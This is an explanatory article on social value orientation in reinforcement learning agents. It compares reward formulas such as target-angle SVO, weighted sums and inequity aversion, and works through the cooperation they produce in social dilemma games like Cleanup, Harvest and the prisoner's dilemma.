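# Social value orientation in reinforcement learning agents: how it produces cooperation and what agents must know about each other's rewards

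## Learning agents, social dilemmas and the psychology of social value orientation

Social value orientation (SVO) measures how much weight a person puts on other people's outcomes relative to their own. Psychologists have used it since the 1960s to explain why some people cooperate where a purely selfish person would not. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues at DeepMind applied the measure to learning agents. They gave the agents an orientation and trained them together in games where selfish behaviour benefits the individual agent but harms the group.

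### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by acting in an environment. At each step it receives an observation (here, usually a small picture), picks an action and gets back a number, the extrinsic reward, but it isn't told which action was right. The agent's policy is the rule that turns an observation into probabilities over actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more likely. To judge what is usual, many agents, including those of McKee and colleagues, also learn to estimate how much reward to expect from the current situation. The adjustment then depends on how far the actual reward was above or below that estimate.

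Agents are trained to maximize a discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%. This discounting matters a good deal in games where cooperating means being patient.

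Researchers call a setting with several agents a partially observable Markov game. The environment has a state, and each agent sees only part of it. All the agents act at once, and their joint action, together with some chance, determines the next state and each agent's reward. In one of the DeepMind games, the map measures 24 by 26 cells and each agent sees a 15 by 15 window centred on itself, which covers at most 36% of the map. An independent learner treats its peers, the other agents in the game, as part of the environment. It learns from its own observations and reward and has no access to its peers' policies. Because the peers are learning too, the environment it faces keeps changing.

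### Social dilemmas, in one move and in a thousand

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest case of the trouble. MacCoun and Polcz (2017), in *Social Propensities*, a working paper from Stanford Law School, give a version with these payoffs, "you" first in each cell:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
| **You defect** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Whatever the other player does, you gain 4 by defecting. The other player has the same payoffs, so two selfish players end up with 4 each when they could have had 8 each. The general pattern is T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect on a cooperator (12) exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation (8), which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection (4), which exceeds the sucker's payoff (0). The conflict is sharper in some games than in others. Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues (2018) measure this in *Social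 Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* with the index (R − P)/(T − S), where lower means sharper. The game in the table above scores 0.33. The human experiments for which they could calculate the index averaged 0.38, so this game is fairly typical.

A sequential social dilemma spreads the same conflict over many steps. Cooperation is a pattern of behaviour made up of hundreds of moves, rather than a single action, and the agent has to discover it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) observed that models from behavioural economics could explain human cooperation only in payoff tables like the one above, where no state persists from one move to the next. Much of the research on SVO agents uses a handful of games that have such a state, or at least give agents more options than a table does.

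In Cleanup, agents receive a reward of +1 for each apple they collect in an orchard. A nearby river steadily fills with pollution, which slows apple growth and stops it past a threshold. Agents can clean the river, but they must leave the orchard to get close enough, and cleaning earns no reward. All the agents benefit when someone cleans, but each gets more reward if another agent does the cleaning.

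In Harvest, the apples are already there and grow back faster when other apples remain nearby, so agents cooperate by holding off from eating them. HarvestPatch is a variant with the apples in separate patches. Once agents have eaten the last apple in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the episode, however many apples remain elsewhere. In the DeepMind versions of Cleanup and HarvestPatch, five agents play for 1000 steps, and each has a punishment beam that takes 50 points from the agent it hits and 1 point from the agent that uses it.

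In Coins, two agents collect coins on a small grid, where each coin matches one agent's colour. An agent gets +1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent gets −2. Two agents that pick up every coin they can therefore get zero reward on average, while two that collect only their own colour both get positive reward. In Escape Room, an agent that leaves through a door gets a large reward, typically +10, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull a lever. Agents that pull the lever get −1 and do not escape, so a selfish agent has no reason to pull it, even though the group needs some agents to do so.

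Independent selfish learners do badly in these games. When McKee and colleagues trained populations of selfish agents in Cleanup and HarvestPatch, returns began below zero because the agents kept hitting one another with the beam. The agents soon learned to stop, but they did not learn to cooperate. In HarvestPatch, their collective return, the total a group earns in an episode, settled at about 588, roughly 38% of that of the best populations in the same experiments. In Cleanup, it settled at about −10, and hardly any agents ate.

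Part of the explanation is the incentive itself. An agent standing beside the last apple of a patch gets a certain +1 by eating it. Leaving it brings a reward only later, and only if all four peers leave it too. Cleanup also makes cooperation hard to discover. An agent still acting at random would have to walk to the river, clean enough to bring the pollution below the threshold, walk back and find new apples that its peers had not already taken, all before it received any reward it could connect with cleaning. Temporal credit assignment means connecting a reward with the much earlier action that earned it. Hughes and colleagues found that inequity aversion, a social preference that penalises unequal rewards, helped agents cooperate partly by making this easier. In a one-shot payoff table, a social preference can change only which behaviour is worth most, but in a learning agent it can also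 change how soon the agent gets a signal about that behaviour.

### From choices between splits to an angle

The psychologists who invented SVO were trying to infer motives from behaviour. This is difficult in a prisoner's dilemma, because a person who defects may be greedy, or may expect the other player to defect and not want to be exploited. In 1968, David Messick and Charles McClintock separated motives from these beliefs with the decomposed game, in which one person alone chooses between allocations of points to themselves and somebody else. Nobody else's move affects the result, so the chooser has no need to predict one. One item from a later questionnaire of this kind, which Pletzer and colleagues reprint, offers 500 points for you and 500 for the other person, or 560 and 300, or 490 and 90. The first option has the largest total, the second gives you the most points, and the third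 puts you furthest ahead of the other person but gives you 70 fewer points than the second.

Five years later, Griesinger and Livingston represented the categories geometrically, in a plane with a person's own payoff on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical one. An orientation is a direction in this plane, and its angle expresses the relative weights that a person gives to the two payoffs. The older categories are particular angles on a ring. At 0° only one's own payoff counts (selfish, or "individualistic" in the psychologists' vocabulary), at 45° both count equally (prosocial), at 90° only the other's counts (altruistic), and at −45° the person wants the largest possible lead over the other (competitive). For a payoff of s to oneself and o to the other, the angle is θ = arctan(o/s). Past 90°, the ring has regions with labels such as "martyr", where one's own payoff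 gets a negative weight. McKee and colleagues kept their agents between 0° and 90°.

Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, supplied a now widely used way of finding a person's angle, the slider measure. It has six main items, and each offers a range of splits along a line. This is one of them:

| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
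| You receive | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 93 | 91 | 89 | 87 | 85 |
| Other receives | 50 | 54 | 59 | 63 | 68 | 72 | 76 | 81 | 85 |

Moving from left to right, each point you give up brings the other person about 2.3 points. A selfish person stays at the left end, while a prosocial person and an altruist both go to the right, so the measure needs more than one item to tell those two apart. Another item runs from 85 each to 50 for you and 100 for the other person, and only the altruist chooses the 50. The score is the arctangent of the average amount given minus 50, divided by the average amount kept minus 50, with both averages taken over the six items.

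Scores on the slider test and the orientation angles of agents share a name and a formula, but their values are not directly comparable. The test's six items cover only part of the ring, so a perfectly consistent altruist scores 61.39° rather than 90°, and a perfect competitor scores −16.26° rather than −45°. Scores between 22.45° and 57.15° count as prosocial. A person who scores 60° is therefore close to the altruistic end of the test, while an agent with an orientation of 60° still gives its own reward substantial weight.

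The slider is a reliable test. Of 46 people who took it twice, a week apart, 41 landed in the same category. The angles from the two sessions correlated at 0.915, compared with 0.599 for an older test based on the full ring. The sample was small and the interval short, but *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, an independent check on 88 students over a longer interval, also found the slider the most repeatable of the three common tests. It also found that the slider classifies random answers unevenly.

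Averaged over all the tests and sessions in the study by Murphy and colleagues, about 59% of participants were prosocial, 35% individualistic and only about 3% competitive, and the angles varied widely within each group. Nine extra slider items distinguish prosocial people who want the largest total payoff from those who want equal shares. Of 79 consistently prosocial participants, 54% leaned towards equality and 45% towards the largest total.

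### Given and effective payoffs

Interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978, is the usual explanation for why a preference for certain splits changes what people do in a dilemma. In this theory, people start with the *given* payoff table of the situation. They transform it according to what they care about, sometimes deliberately and sometimes without thinking, and then act on the resulting *effective* table. Van Lange, De Cremer and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Interest and Beyond*, trace the theory to Messick and McClintock's work on decomposed games, after which Thibaut and Kelley dropped the assumption of rational self-interest they had started from in 1959.

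MacCoun and Polcz rework the example for players who care about the joint total. The outcome is now worth 16 to each player if both cooperate, 12 if one defects, and 8 if both defect. Defecting therefore loses a player 4 whatever the other does, instead of gaining 4 as it did before. The table below shows what each outcome of the original game is worth to you if you care about your own payoff, the total, your lead over the other player, or equality (scored as minus the gap between the two payoffs).

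| Outcome | Own payoff (given) | Total | Lead | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| You cooperate, other defects | 0 | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| You defect, other cooperates | 12 | 12 | 12 | −12 |
| Both defect | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who cares about the total payoff should always cooperate, and someone who cares about their lead over the other player should always defect. Someone who cares about equality should do whatever they expect the other player to do, so two such people can settle into mutual cooperation or, just as stably, mutual defection. Both the second and the fourth column count as "prosocial" in everyday speech and in many of the questionnaires.

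Reinforcement learning uses this scheme almost unchanged. The extrinsic reward corresponds to the given payoff, and the agent learns from an effective reward computed from its own and its peers' extrinsic rewards.

### How well orientation predicts human cooperation

Social value orientation predicts cooperation reasonably well for a personality measure, but not very well in absolute terms. Balliet, Parks and Joireman (2009), in *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 82 studies and found a correlation of 0.30 between orientation and cooperation, which accounts for 9% of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.39 in studies that did not pay participants according to their choices and 0.23 in studies that did, which suggests that some of the generosity appears only when it costs no money. Murphy and colleagues found almost the same correlation as the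 paid studies, 0.239, when 100 people took the slider test and then played a single prisoner's dilemma with a chance of real money. Balliet and colleagues also found a somewhat stronger link in games where players cooperate by contributing (0.29) than in games where they cooperate by holding back (0.22). Cleanup resembles the first type and Harvest the second, though the difference may not carry over to software.

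Later work found an effect of about the same size. Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, compared 51 personality traits across 770 studies and six kinds of economic game. SVO had the strongest correlation with behaviour, at 0.26 overall and 0.28 in social dilemmas, after correction for unreliable measurement. It predicted behaviour best where one player could exploit another, and had almost no correlation with behaviour among people who could only accept or refuse an offer (−0.03). Thielmann and colleagues caution that SVO tests are themselves games about dividing points, so some of the correlation found throughout this literature probably comes from the similarity between the tests and the games.

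Cooperation is also related to beliefs about the other player, which the decomposed games were designed to remove. Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.317 between orientation and cooperation, from 39 studies with 5,521 people. The correlation between cooperating and *expecting the other to cooperate* was twice as large, at 0.626. Prosocial people expected more cooperation than selfish people did, and this difference accounted for a bit over a third of the effect of orientation in the statistical model. If prosocial people simply maximised the total, their expectations should hardly matter in a game like the one above, where cooperating is best for them either way. Their behaviour looks more like the equality column. But a preference for equality cannot fully explain the results, because expecting cooperation also made selfish people more likely to cooperate, and the effect was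 nearly as strong.

All of this evidence comes from people who knew what the other person stood to receive. The slider sheet shows both amounts for every option, in the same unit, before the participant chooses. MacCoun and Polcz wanted to infer orientations without any standard questionnaire, but they still needed choices among "known outcome pairs on a common metric of value". An agent in Cleanup, by contrast, observes only the coloured cells in a window and its own reward. A peer may be eating apples outside that window, and even when the peer is in view, the agent cannot see the peer's reward.

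## Two formulas for weighing one's own reward against others'

An agent that sees what every peer earns at each step still needs a rule for turning those rewards into an effective reward. Researchers use the name SVO for two such rules. Both compute the effective reward from the agent's own extrinsic reward, r, the mean extrinsic reward of its peers, m, and an orientation angle, θ. But they can rank the same outcomes differently, so a result obtained with one may not hold for the other.

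McKee and colleagues introduced the target-angle form in 2020. The agent first computes the reward angle φ, which expresses the observed split of reward as an angle:

φ = arctan(m / r)

Its effective reward is then

U = r − w · |θ − φ|

where w is a weight. The agent keeps its whole extrinsic reward, minus a penalty that grows with the gap between the split it observes and the split its orientation prescribes.

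The weighted-sum form followed two years later. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in an appendix to the extended version of *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, replaced the penalty with

U = r · cos θ + m · sin θ

In Griesinger and Livingston's plane, the pair (r, m) is a point, and U measures how far that point lies along a line at angle θ. This formula has no w to set. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) used the same formula. McKee, Bai and Fiske present the formula as a new implementation of the 2020 idea, but it also changes what the agent prefers.

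### The same two outcomes under both formulas

In one example outcome, the agent earns 3 and its peers average 1, and in another, everyone earns 2. The reward angles of these outcomes are 18.4° and 45°. The table gives the effective reward of each outcome for three orientations, with w measured per degree.

| Orientation | Weighted sum, (3, 1) | Weighted sum, (2, 2) | Target angle, (3, 1) | Target angle, (2, 2) |
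|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | 2 | 3 − 18.4w | 2 − 45w |
| 45° | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3 − 26.6w | 2 |
| 90° | 1 | 2 | 3 − 71.6w | 2 − 45w |

The selfish agent prefers (3, 1) under either formula. At 45°, the weighted-sum agent is indifferent because r and m add up to 4 in both outcomes, while the target-angle agent prefers (2, 2) if w is above about 0.038 per degree. At 90°, the weighted-sum agent prefers (2, 2) because its peers get more.

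The target-angle agent at 90° also switches to (2, 2), at the same w as the agent at 45°, because moving from (3, 1) to (2, 2) brings the reward angle 26.6° closer to either target. This formula therefore ranks outcomes identically for orientations of 45° and 90° unless the agent's peers earn more than it does.

### Equality or equal weight

At 45°, the target-angle form rewards equality, while the weighted-sum form gives equal weight to r and m. Suppose everyone has a reward of 2 and the agent could raise its peers' mean to 3 without lowering its own reward. The weighted-sum agent would gain 0.71 by doing so, but the target-angle agent would lose 11.3w because the reward angle would rise from its 45° target to 56.3°.

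Under the target-angle form, an agent can gain by destroying its own reward. Suppose an agent with a target of 90° has a reward of 3 while its peers average 1. If it throws away 2 points, its reward angle rises from 18.4° to 45°, closer to the target, although no one's reward increases. This increases the agent's utility if w exceeds about 0.075 per degree. A weighted-sum agent with an angle between 0° and 90° never gains by destroying reward.

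These two kinds of agent resemble the two kinds of prosocial person that the extra slider items separate, those who want equal shares and those who want the largest total. But a weighted-sum agent at 45° maximises the total only when there are two players. In a group of five, it gives each of its four peers a quarter of the weight it gives itself. To maximise the group's total, it would need tan θ = 4, an angle of about 76°.

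Some results from Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast social dilemma games, fit this reading of the target-angle form. They chose w for agents at 90° and then varied the angle with w fixed. In their open version of Harvest, groups at 45° had a return of 68, slightly below the 80 for groups at 0°, while groups at 90° had a return of 255. Equal rewards alone don't prevent overharvesting, since agents that strip an orchard together can all end up with equally little. In Coins, where taking the other agent's coin immediately makes the rewards unequal, groups at 45° did almost as well as groups at 90° (160 against 162).

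The altruists in open Harvest also left an average of 37.7 apples on the map, compared with 23.7 for agents trained on a reward common to the whole group. The agents trained on the common reward had a return of 420. Guo and colleagues explain that SVO agents may avoid picking apples so that others can have them, which makes the harvest less efficient. Under the formula, they have a reason to do this even when no peer is near enough to eat the apple.

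### A small penalty at every step

McKee and colleagues tried several values of w on populations of altruists and kept the one with the highest collective return, which was 0.2 in HarvestPatch and 0.1 in Cleanup. They do not say whether the gap in the penalty is in degrees or radians, which changes its size by a factor of 57. In the example above, a weight of 0.2 per degree makes the agents at 45° and 90° prefer the equal split. With 0.2 per radian, all three agents prefer (3, 1), because those two switch to the equal split only when the weight reaches about 2.2 per radian.

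Radians seem much more likely. A gap of 90° lasting a whole 1000-step episode would reduce an agent's reward by 18,000 points if w is per degree, and by 314 if it is per radian. In the best HarvestPatch populations, the average agent earned about 310 points per episode, so the per-degree penalty would have made the apples almost irrelevant.

Even per radian, 0.2 is a stronger incentive than a single step suggests, because the agent gets the point for an apple once but incurs the penalty at every step while the gap lasts. A gap of 26.6° subtracts 0.093 per step, which adds up to more than an apple after 11 steps and to 93 points over a full episode. By comparison, the average agent earned less than one point every three steps even in those best populations, and about one every eight or nine in the selfish ones. Discounting reduces the total, but at γ = 0.99 a gap that never closes is still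 equivalent to losing about nine apples now.

A value of w that works well in one setting is a poor guide to what will work in another. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) searched for the best weight for agents at 45° and chose 0.02 in Harvest and 0.004 in Coins, with a different learning algorithm.

### Why the rewards need smoothing

In a game like Cleanup, the reward angle is undefined at most steps, because nobody earns anything and arctan(0/0) has no value. When only one agent eats an apple, its angle is 0° and everyone else's is 90°, no matter how fairly the group shares its apples over time.

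The usual remedy comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, who needed to compare agents that earn their rewards at different steps. They replaced each agent's reward with a smoothed reward, a running sum that decays:

eₜ = γλ · eₜ₋₁ + rₜ

Here γ is the discount factor and λ sets the speed of the decay. With γ = 0.99 and the λ of 0.9 that Demir and colleagues used, the reward from an apple loses half its weight in about six steps. McKee and colleagues smooth the rewards inside the penalty in the same way.

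If two agents take turns, each eating an apple every other step, the reward angle without smoothing jumps between 0° and 90°. An agent with a target of 45° is then penalized for a 45° gap at every step, even though the two share the apples equally. With the values above, the smoothed angle stays between 41.7° and 48.3°, within 3.3° of the target.

Smoothing can also make the penalty last a long time. When nobody earns anything, all the running sums shrink by the same factor, so their ratio, and therefore the angle, stays the same. After unequal rewards, the agent receives the same penalty at every step until somebody earns a reward again. Before the first reward of an episode, the sums are all zero and the angle is undefined, so the programmer has to pick a value.

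The weighted-sum form does not have this problem. A step without rewards contributes zero, and the discounted total equals cos θ times the agent's own return plus sin θ times the mean return of its peers, regardless of which agents receive rewards at which steps. Madhushani and colleagues use no smoothing.

There is also a hybrid. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, take the weighted sum of the *smoothed* rewards, multiply it by a strength α, and add the result to the agent's ordinary reward:

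U = r + α · (e · cos θ + ē · sin θ)

where e is the agent's own smoothed reward and ē is the mean of its peers'. The agent's own reward now enters twice, so the stated angle overstates how much the agent cares about others. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.9 and, for illustration, α = 0.1, an agent labelled 90° makes the same trade-offs over a long episode as an ordinary weighted-sum agent at about 40°.

### Negative rewards

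When rewards can be negative, the target-angle form can also give opposite outcomes the same angle. If an agent earns 1 while its peers lose 1, the reward angle is arctan(−1/1), or −45°. If the agent loses 1 while its peers gain 1, the angle is arctan(1/−1), also −45°. Demir and colleagues point out that the agent is acting selfishly in the first case and very altruistically in the second. The formula penalizes an altruist with a target of 90° for a gap of 135° in both cases, even though it sacrificed its own reward for the group in the second. Likewise, the angle is 45°, indicating equal rewards, whether all agents lose 50 points or all gain 50.

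These cases arise in the standard games whenever an agent takes the other's coin in Coins or fires the punishment beam at a peer in Cleanup or HarvestPatch. With the smoothing values above, the penalty from a single 50-point hit takes 34 steps to fade to the size of one apple's reward. Early in training, when agents fire the beam often, the angle may be a poor measure of who is being generous. Demir and colleagues found that even the best settings of target-angle SVO did worse than inequity aversion in ordinary Coins. The sign problem may have contributed, though they don't attribute the result to it.

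One fix is to use the signs of both rewards to place the point on the full ring, which separates the selfish case (−45°) from the self-sacrificing one (135°). Demir and colleagues instead rescale each agent's smoothed reward to lie between 0 and 1, a step they introduced mainly for agents whose rewards are on different scales. The weighted sum already separates the two cases. For the selfish outcome (1, −1), it gives 1 at 0° and −1 at 90°, and for the self-sacrificing outcome (−1, 1), it gives −1 at 0° and 1 at 90°.

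### Prosocial rewards and inequity aversion

The weighted-sum form is close to an older and simpler idea, the plain prosocial reward, which adds a share of the peers' reward to the agent's own:

U = r + α · m

If α = tan θ, this is the weighted sum divided by cos θ. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change which policy is best, so a prosocial agent with α = 1 has the same preferences as a weighted-sum agent at 45°. The angle formula also includes the case of 90°, where the agent's own reward has zero weight, and it keeps the weights bounded as θ approaches 90°. The overall size of the rewards can still affect training.

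Inequity aversion is closer to the target-angle form. Hughes and colleagues adapted it from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For a group of N agents, the effective reward of agent i is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N−1) · Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N−1) · Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

with each sum running over the peers j. The α term penalises earning less than others, a simple model of envy, and the β term penalises earning more, a simple model of guilt. Applied to a single step without smoothing, the formula values (3, 1) at 3 − 2β if every peer earns 1, and (2, 2) at 2, so the agent prefers the equal split when β is above 0.5.

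Neither inequity aversion nor a 45° target penalizes equal rewards, but they measure inequality differently. The reward angle depends on the ratio of the agent's reward to its peers' average reward, so (3, 1) and (30, 10) incur the same penalty. The inequity formula penalizes the second gap ten times as much. It also compares the agent with each peer separately. If an agent has 2 while one peer has 0 and another has 4, the peers' average is 2 and the angle is 45°, but the inequity formula penalizes both gaps.

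The separate weights also let envy and guilt differ in strength, which a single target of 45° cannot express. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Guilt worked better in Cleanup, but enough of the group had to have it. Envy worked better in Harvest, even when only one agent in five had it, because that agent used the beam on peers that took too much.

### Combining altruism and fairness

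Caring about others' rewards and caring about equality need not be alternatives. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, a paper posted online in July 2026, combine them in one formula. For two agents it is

U = (a · R^ρ + (1 − a) · M^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where R is the agent's own return and M is its peer's. The number a sets how selfish the agent is, and ρ sets how much it minds inequality. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum. (The paper puts indifference to inequality at ρ = 0, but this doesn't match the formula.) As ρ falls, an outcome that leaves either agent with very little loses value, and in the limit only the smaller return counts.

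The table applies the settings for Cleanup, a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, to different ways of dividing 4 points.

| Own return, peer's return | Plain weighted sum (ρ = 1) | Combined formula (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 3, 1 | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| 1, 3 | 2.4 | 2.21 |
| 0, 4 | 2.8 | 0.67 |

The plain sum is highest when the peer gets everything. The combined formula also favours the peer, but it makes giving everything away a poor choice.

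Returns here are discounted sums of future rewards, which the training program computes from the recorded episode. Smoothed rewards depend on past rewards instead. Mohamed and colleagues observe that this makes an agent that has just cleaned the river seem badly off, although apples will soon grow for it. Using returns still requires every agent to know its peers' rewards.

Wei and colleagues handle negative returns by applying the formula separately to gains and to losses and subtracting the second result from the first. This distinguishes selfish from self-sacrificing outcomes, but it reverses the preference for fairness when the group is losing. A loss of 2 each scores −2, while a loss of 4 that falls entirely on the peer scores higher, at −0.67.

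The main test used two agents in a harder version of Cleanup, where each cleaning attempt failed half the time. Each method had ten training runs. An agent counted as a cleaner if it used the cleaning action at least 50 times per episode.

| Method | Reward per step, whole group | Equality of rewards (1 = equal) | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined altruism and fairness | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
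| Average of both agents' rewards | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |

The average reward is the same whichever agent eats the apples, and when agents were trained on it, one of them ended up with nearly all the apples. In the ordinary version of Cleanup, where cleaning always works, both agents cleaned in six of ten runs with the combined formula and in three of ten with inequity aversion.

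In Harvest, agents using the combined formula earned 0.72 per step, compared with 0.58 for those using the average reward, 0.49 for selfish agents and 0.43 for inequity-averse agents. This evidence is weaker because each method was run with only one random seed.

Wei and colleagues also varied the two settings separately. Lowering a in Cleanup made the agents clean more, but at the lowest values the work and rewards became very unequal. Lowering ρ left total cleaning about the same but spread the work and rewards more evenly. In Harvest with five agents, changing ρ between 1 and −1 made no significant difference, and even −10 did not fully stop the decline in returns during training, so most of the effect there seems to have come from altruism.

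The experiments did not include either form of SVO, so they do not show whether this formula is better. The method differs from inequity aversion in both its formula and its direction in time, so part of its advantage over inequity aversion may come from looking ahead. Wei and colleagues add that a peer's reward is often unrelated to anything the agent did, and that such rewards add noise and slow learning.

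## When the weighting turns defection into cooperation

An agent that cares a little about its peers may still do exactly what a selfish agent would do. The weighting changes its choice only when the angle is large enough to reverse the comparison between two actions. For the weighted-sum form, this angle is easy to calculate in a small payoff table. Below 90°, this form ranks outcomes in the same order as the plain prosocial reward

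r + m · tan θ

An agent will give up at most tan θ points of its own reward to raise its peers' mean reward by one point. This limit is 0 at 0°, 1 at 45° and 1.73 at 60°, and it grows without bound as θ approaches 90°.

Madhushani and colleagues trained agents on three two-player games with the payoffs in the table below. The players walk around a map picking up "cooperate" and "defect" resources. When they interact, the proportions of each resource they hold determine their rewards according to the table.

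| Your payoff when | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| You cooperate, other defects | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| You defect, other cooperates | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The thresholds in this section apply when the agents play each game only once. In a repeated game, even selfish players can sustain cooperation by making their moves depend on earlier ones, so an agent below a threshold may still cooperate.

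### The prisoner's dilemma

If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 tan θ and defecting is worth 5, so cooperating is better when tan θ is above 2/3, or θ is above 33.7°. If the other player defects, cooperating is worth 5 tan θ and defecting is worth 1 + tan θ, so cooperating is better when tan θ is above 1/4, or θ is above 14.0°.

An agent should always defect below 14.0° and always cooperate above 33.7°. Between the two angles, it prefers to do the opposite of what the other player does. Two agents at 25° therefore have two stable outcomes, in each of which one cooperates and the other defects. Together they earn 5 points, compared with 2 for a selfish pair, but the defector gets all 5.

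Madhushani and colleagues trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, all outside the middle band. In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned either to always cooperate or to always defect, as the thresholds suggest.

When an agent at 45° meets a selfish one, it cooperates and gets 0, while the selfish agent defects and gets 5. If both had defected, each would have earned 1. Giving up 1 point to provide 4 is well worth it at 45°, and the agent would make the same choice in every new game, because the formula doesn't depend on how the other player has behaved.

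*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) gives the thresholds for general payoffs as (T − R)/(R − S) against a cooperator and (P − S)/(T − P) against a defector. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine, 2017) derives the first as the condition for stable mutual cooperation. In MacCoun and Polcz's prisoner's dilemma, both ratios are 1/2, so there is no middle band and the agent switches from always defecting to always cooperating at 26.6°.

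The outcome in the middle band depends on whether greed or fear is larger. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and fear is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. In the table above, greed is 2 and fear is 1. If mutual cooperation gave each player 4 and mutual defection gave each 2, greed would be 1 and fear 2, and the thresholds would swap, so an agent would need only 14.0° to cooperate with a cooperator but 33.7° to cooperate with a defector. Between these angles it would prefer to match the other player, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be stable.

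An agent usually has to guess what the other player will do. If it expects cooperation with probability q, it should cooperate when

tan θ ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)]

At q = 1/2, the required angle is 23.2° in both versions of the game. As q rises, the angle rises in the original version and falls in the modified one. Pletzer and colleagues found that people cooperate more when they expect cooperation. A weighted sum predicts this in the modified game, where fear exceeds greed, but predicts the reverse for agents in the middle band in the original game.

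Hashidate extends the analysis to players who know their own altruism but not the other's. When fear exceeds greed, the same payoffs and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are in general can allow both a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium. Cooperation can also collapse because players doubt their beliefs, even if the beliefs are correct.

A utility that penalises very low payoffs can have a similar effect to raising fear. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use the logarithm of each player's payoff, which falls steeply as the payoff nears zero. For two players the utility is log r + α · log m, where r is the player's own payoff and m is the other player's. Mutual cooperation is stable when α is at least log(T/R)/log(R/S). Adding 1 to every payoff in the original dilemma, so that the logarithms exist, gives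 a threshold of α = 0.29, or 16.3°. An agent prefers to cooperate with a defector only above 32.2°, so agents between the two angles prefer to match the other player's action. This change comes from the logarithm, because adding 1 to every payoff doesn't move the thresholds for the ordinary weighted sum.

Under the target-angle form, an agent with a target of 45° defects against a defector whatever the weight w, because defecting gives it 1 with no penalty and cooperating gives it 0 with a penalty. Against a cooperator, it cooperates only if w is above about 2.5 per radian. If the weights of 0.1 and 0.2 that McKee and colleagues chose are per radian, they are too small for any target from 0° to 90° to change a choice in a single play of this table. The penalty has its effect in longer games, where it accumulates over many steps. The thresholds for the weighted sum therefore cannot by themselves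 explain results from populations trained with the target-angle form.

### The stag hunt

In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting a stag, which takes two hunters, and defecting means gathering food alone for a safe 2 points. Mutual cooperation is already stable for selfish players, but mutual defection is stable too, and the weighted sum does not make it unstable. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2 tan θ and defecting is worth 2 + 2 tan θ, so defecting is better at every angle below 90°. A lone hunter gives up its own 2 points without helping the defector, who gets 2 either way.

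The higher an agent's angle θ, the less confident it needs to be that its partner will cooperate, because it gives more weight to what the partner would lose by turning up to hunt alone. An agent should cooperate if it thinks the probability of its partner cooperating is above 1/(2 + 2 tan θ). This threshold is 50% for a selfish agent, 25% at 45°, 18% at 60° and 11% at 75°.

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved a general version of this. They give an agent the utility (1 − α) times its own reward plus α times its partner's, so α = 0.5 corresponds to 45° and α = 1 to 90°. In their model, players start with beliefs about each other, choose the best reply, and update their beliefs after seeing what the other did. Raising either player's α enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to mutual cooperation.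 Above some value of α in either player, learning can settle only on cooperation. In the table above, that value is 1, so only a pure altruist would reach it.

They then trained pairs of agents in a stag hunt where each agent earned 2 points for hunting together and 1 for gathering, and the payoff for hunting alone varied. For example, if an agent loses 2 points by hunting alone, a selfish agent should hunt when it is at least 75% sure its partner will hunt, and an agent at 45° when it is at least 37.5% sure. Making one agent prosocial was almost as effective as making both prosocial, although neither guaranteed a good outcome. The prosocial agent can earn more extrinsic reward itself, because its partner also learns to hunt.

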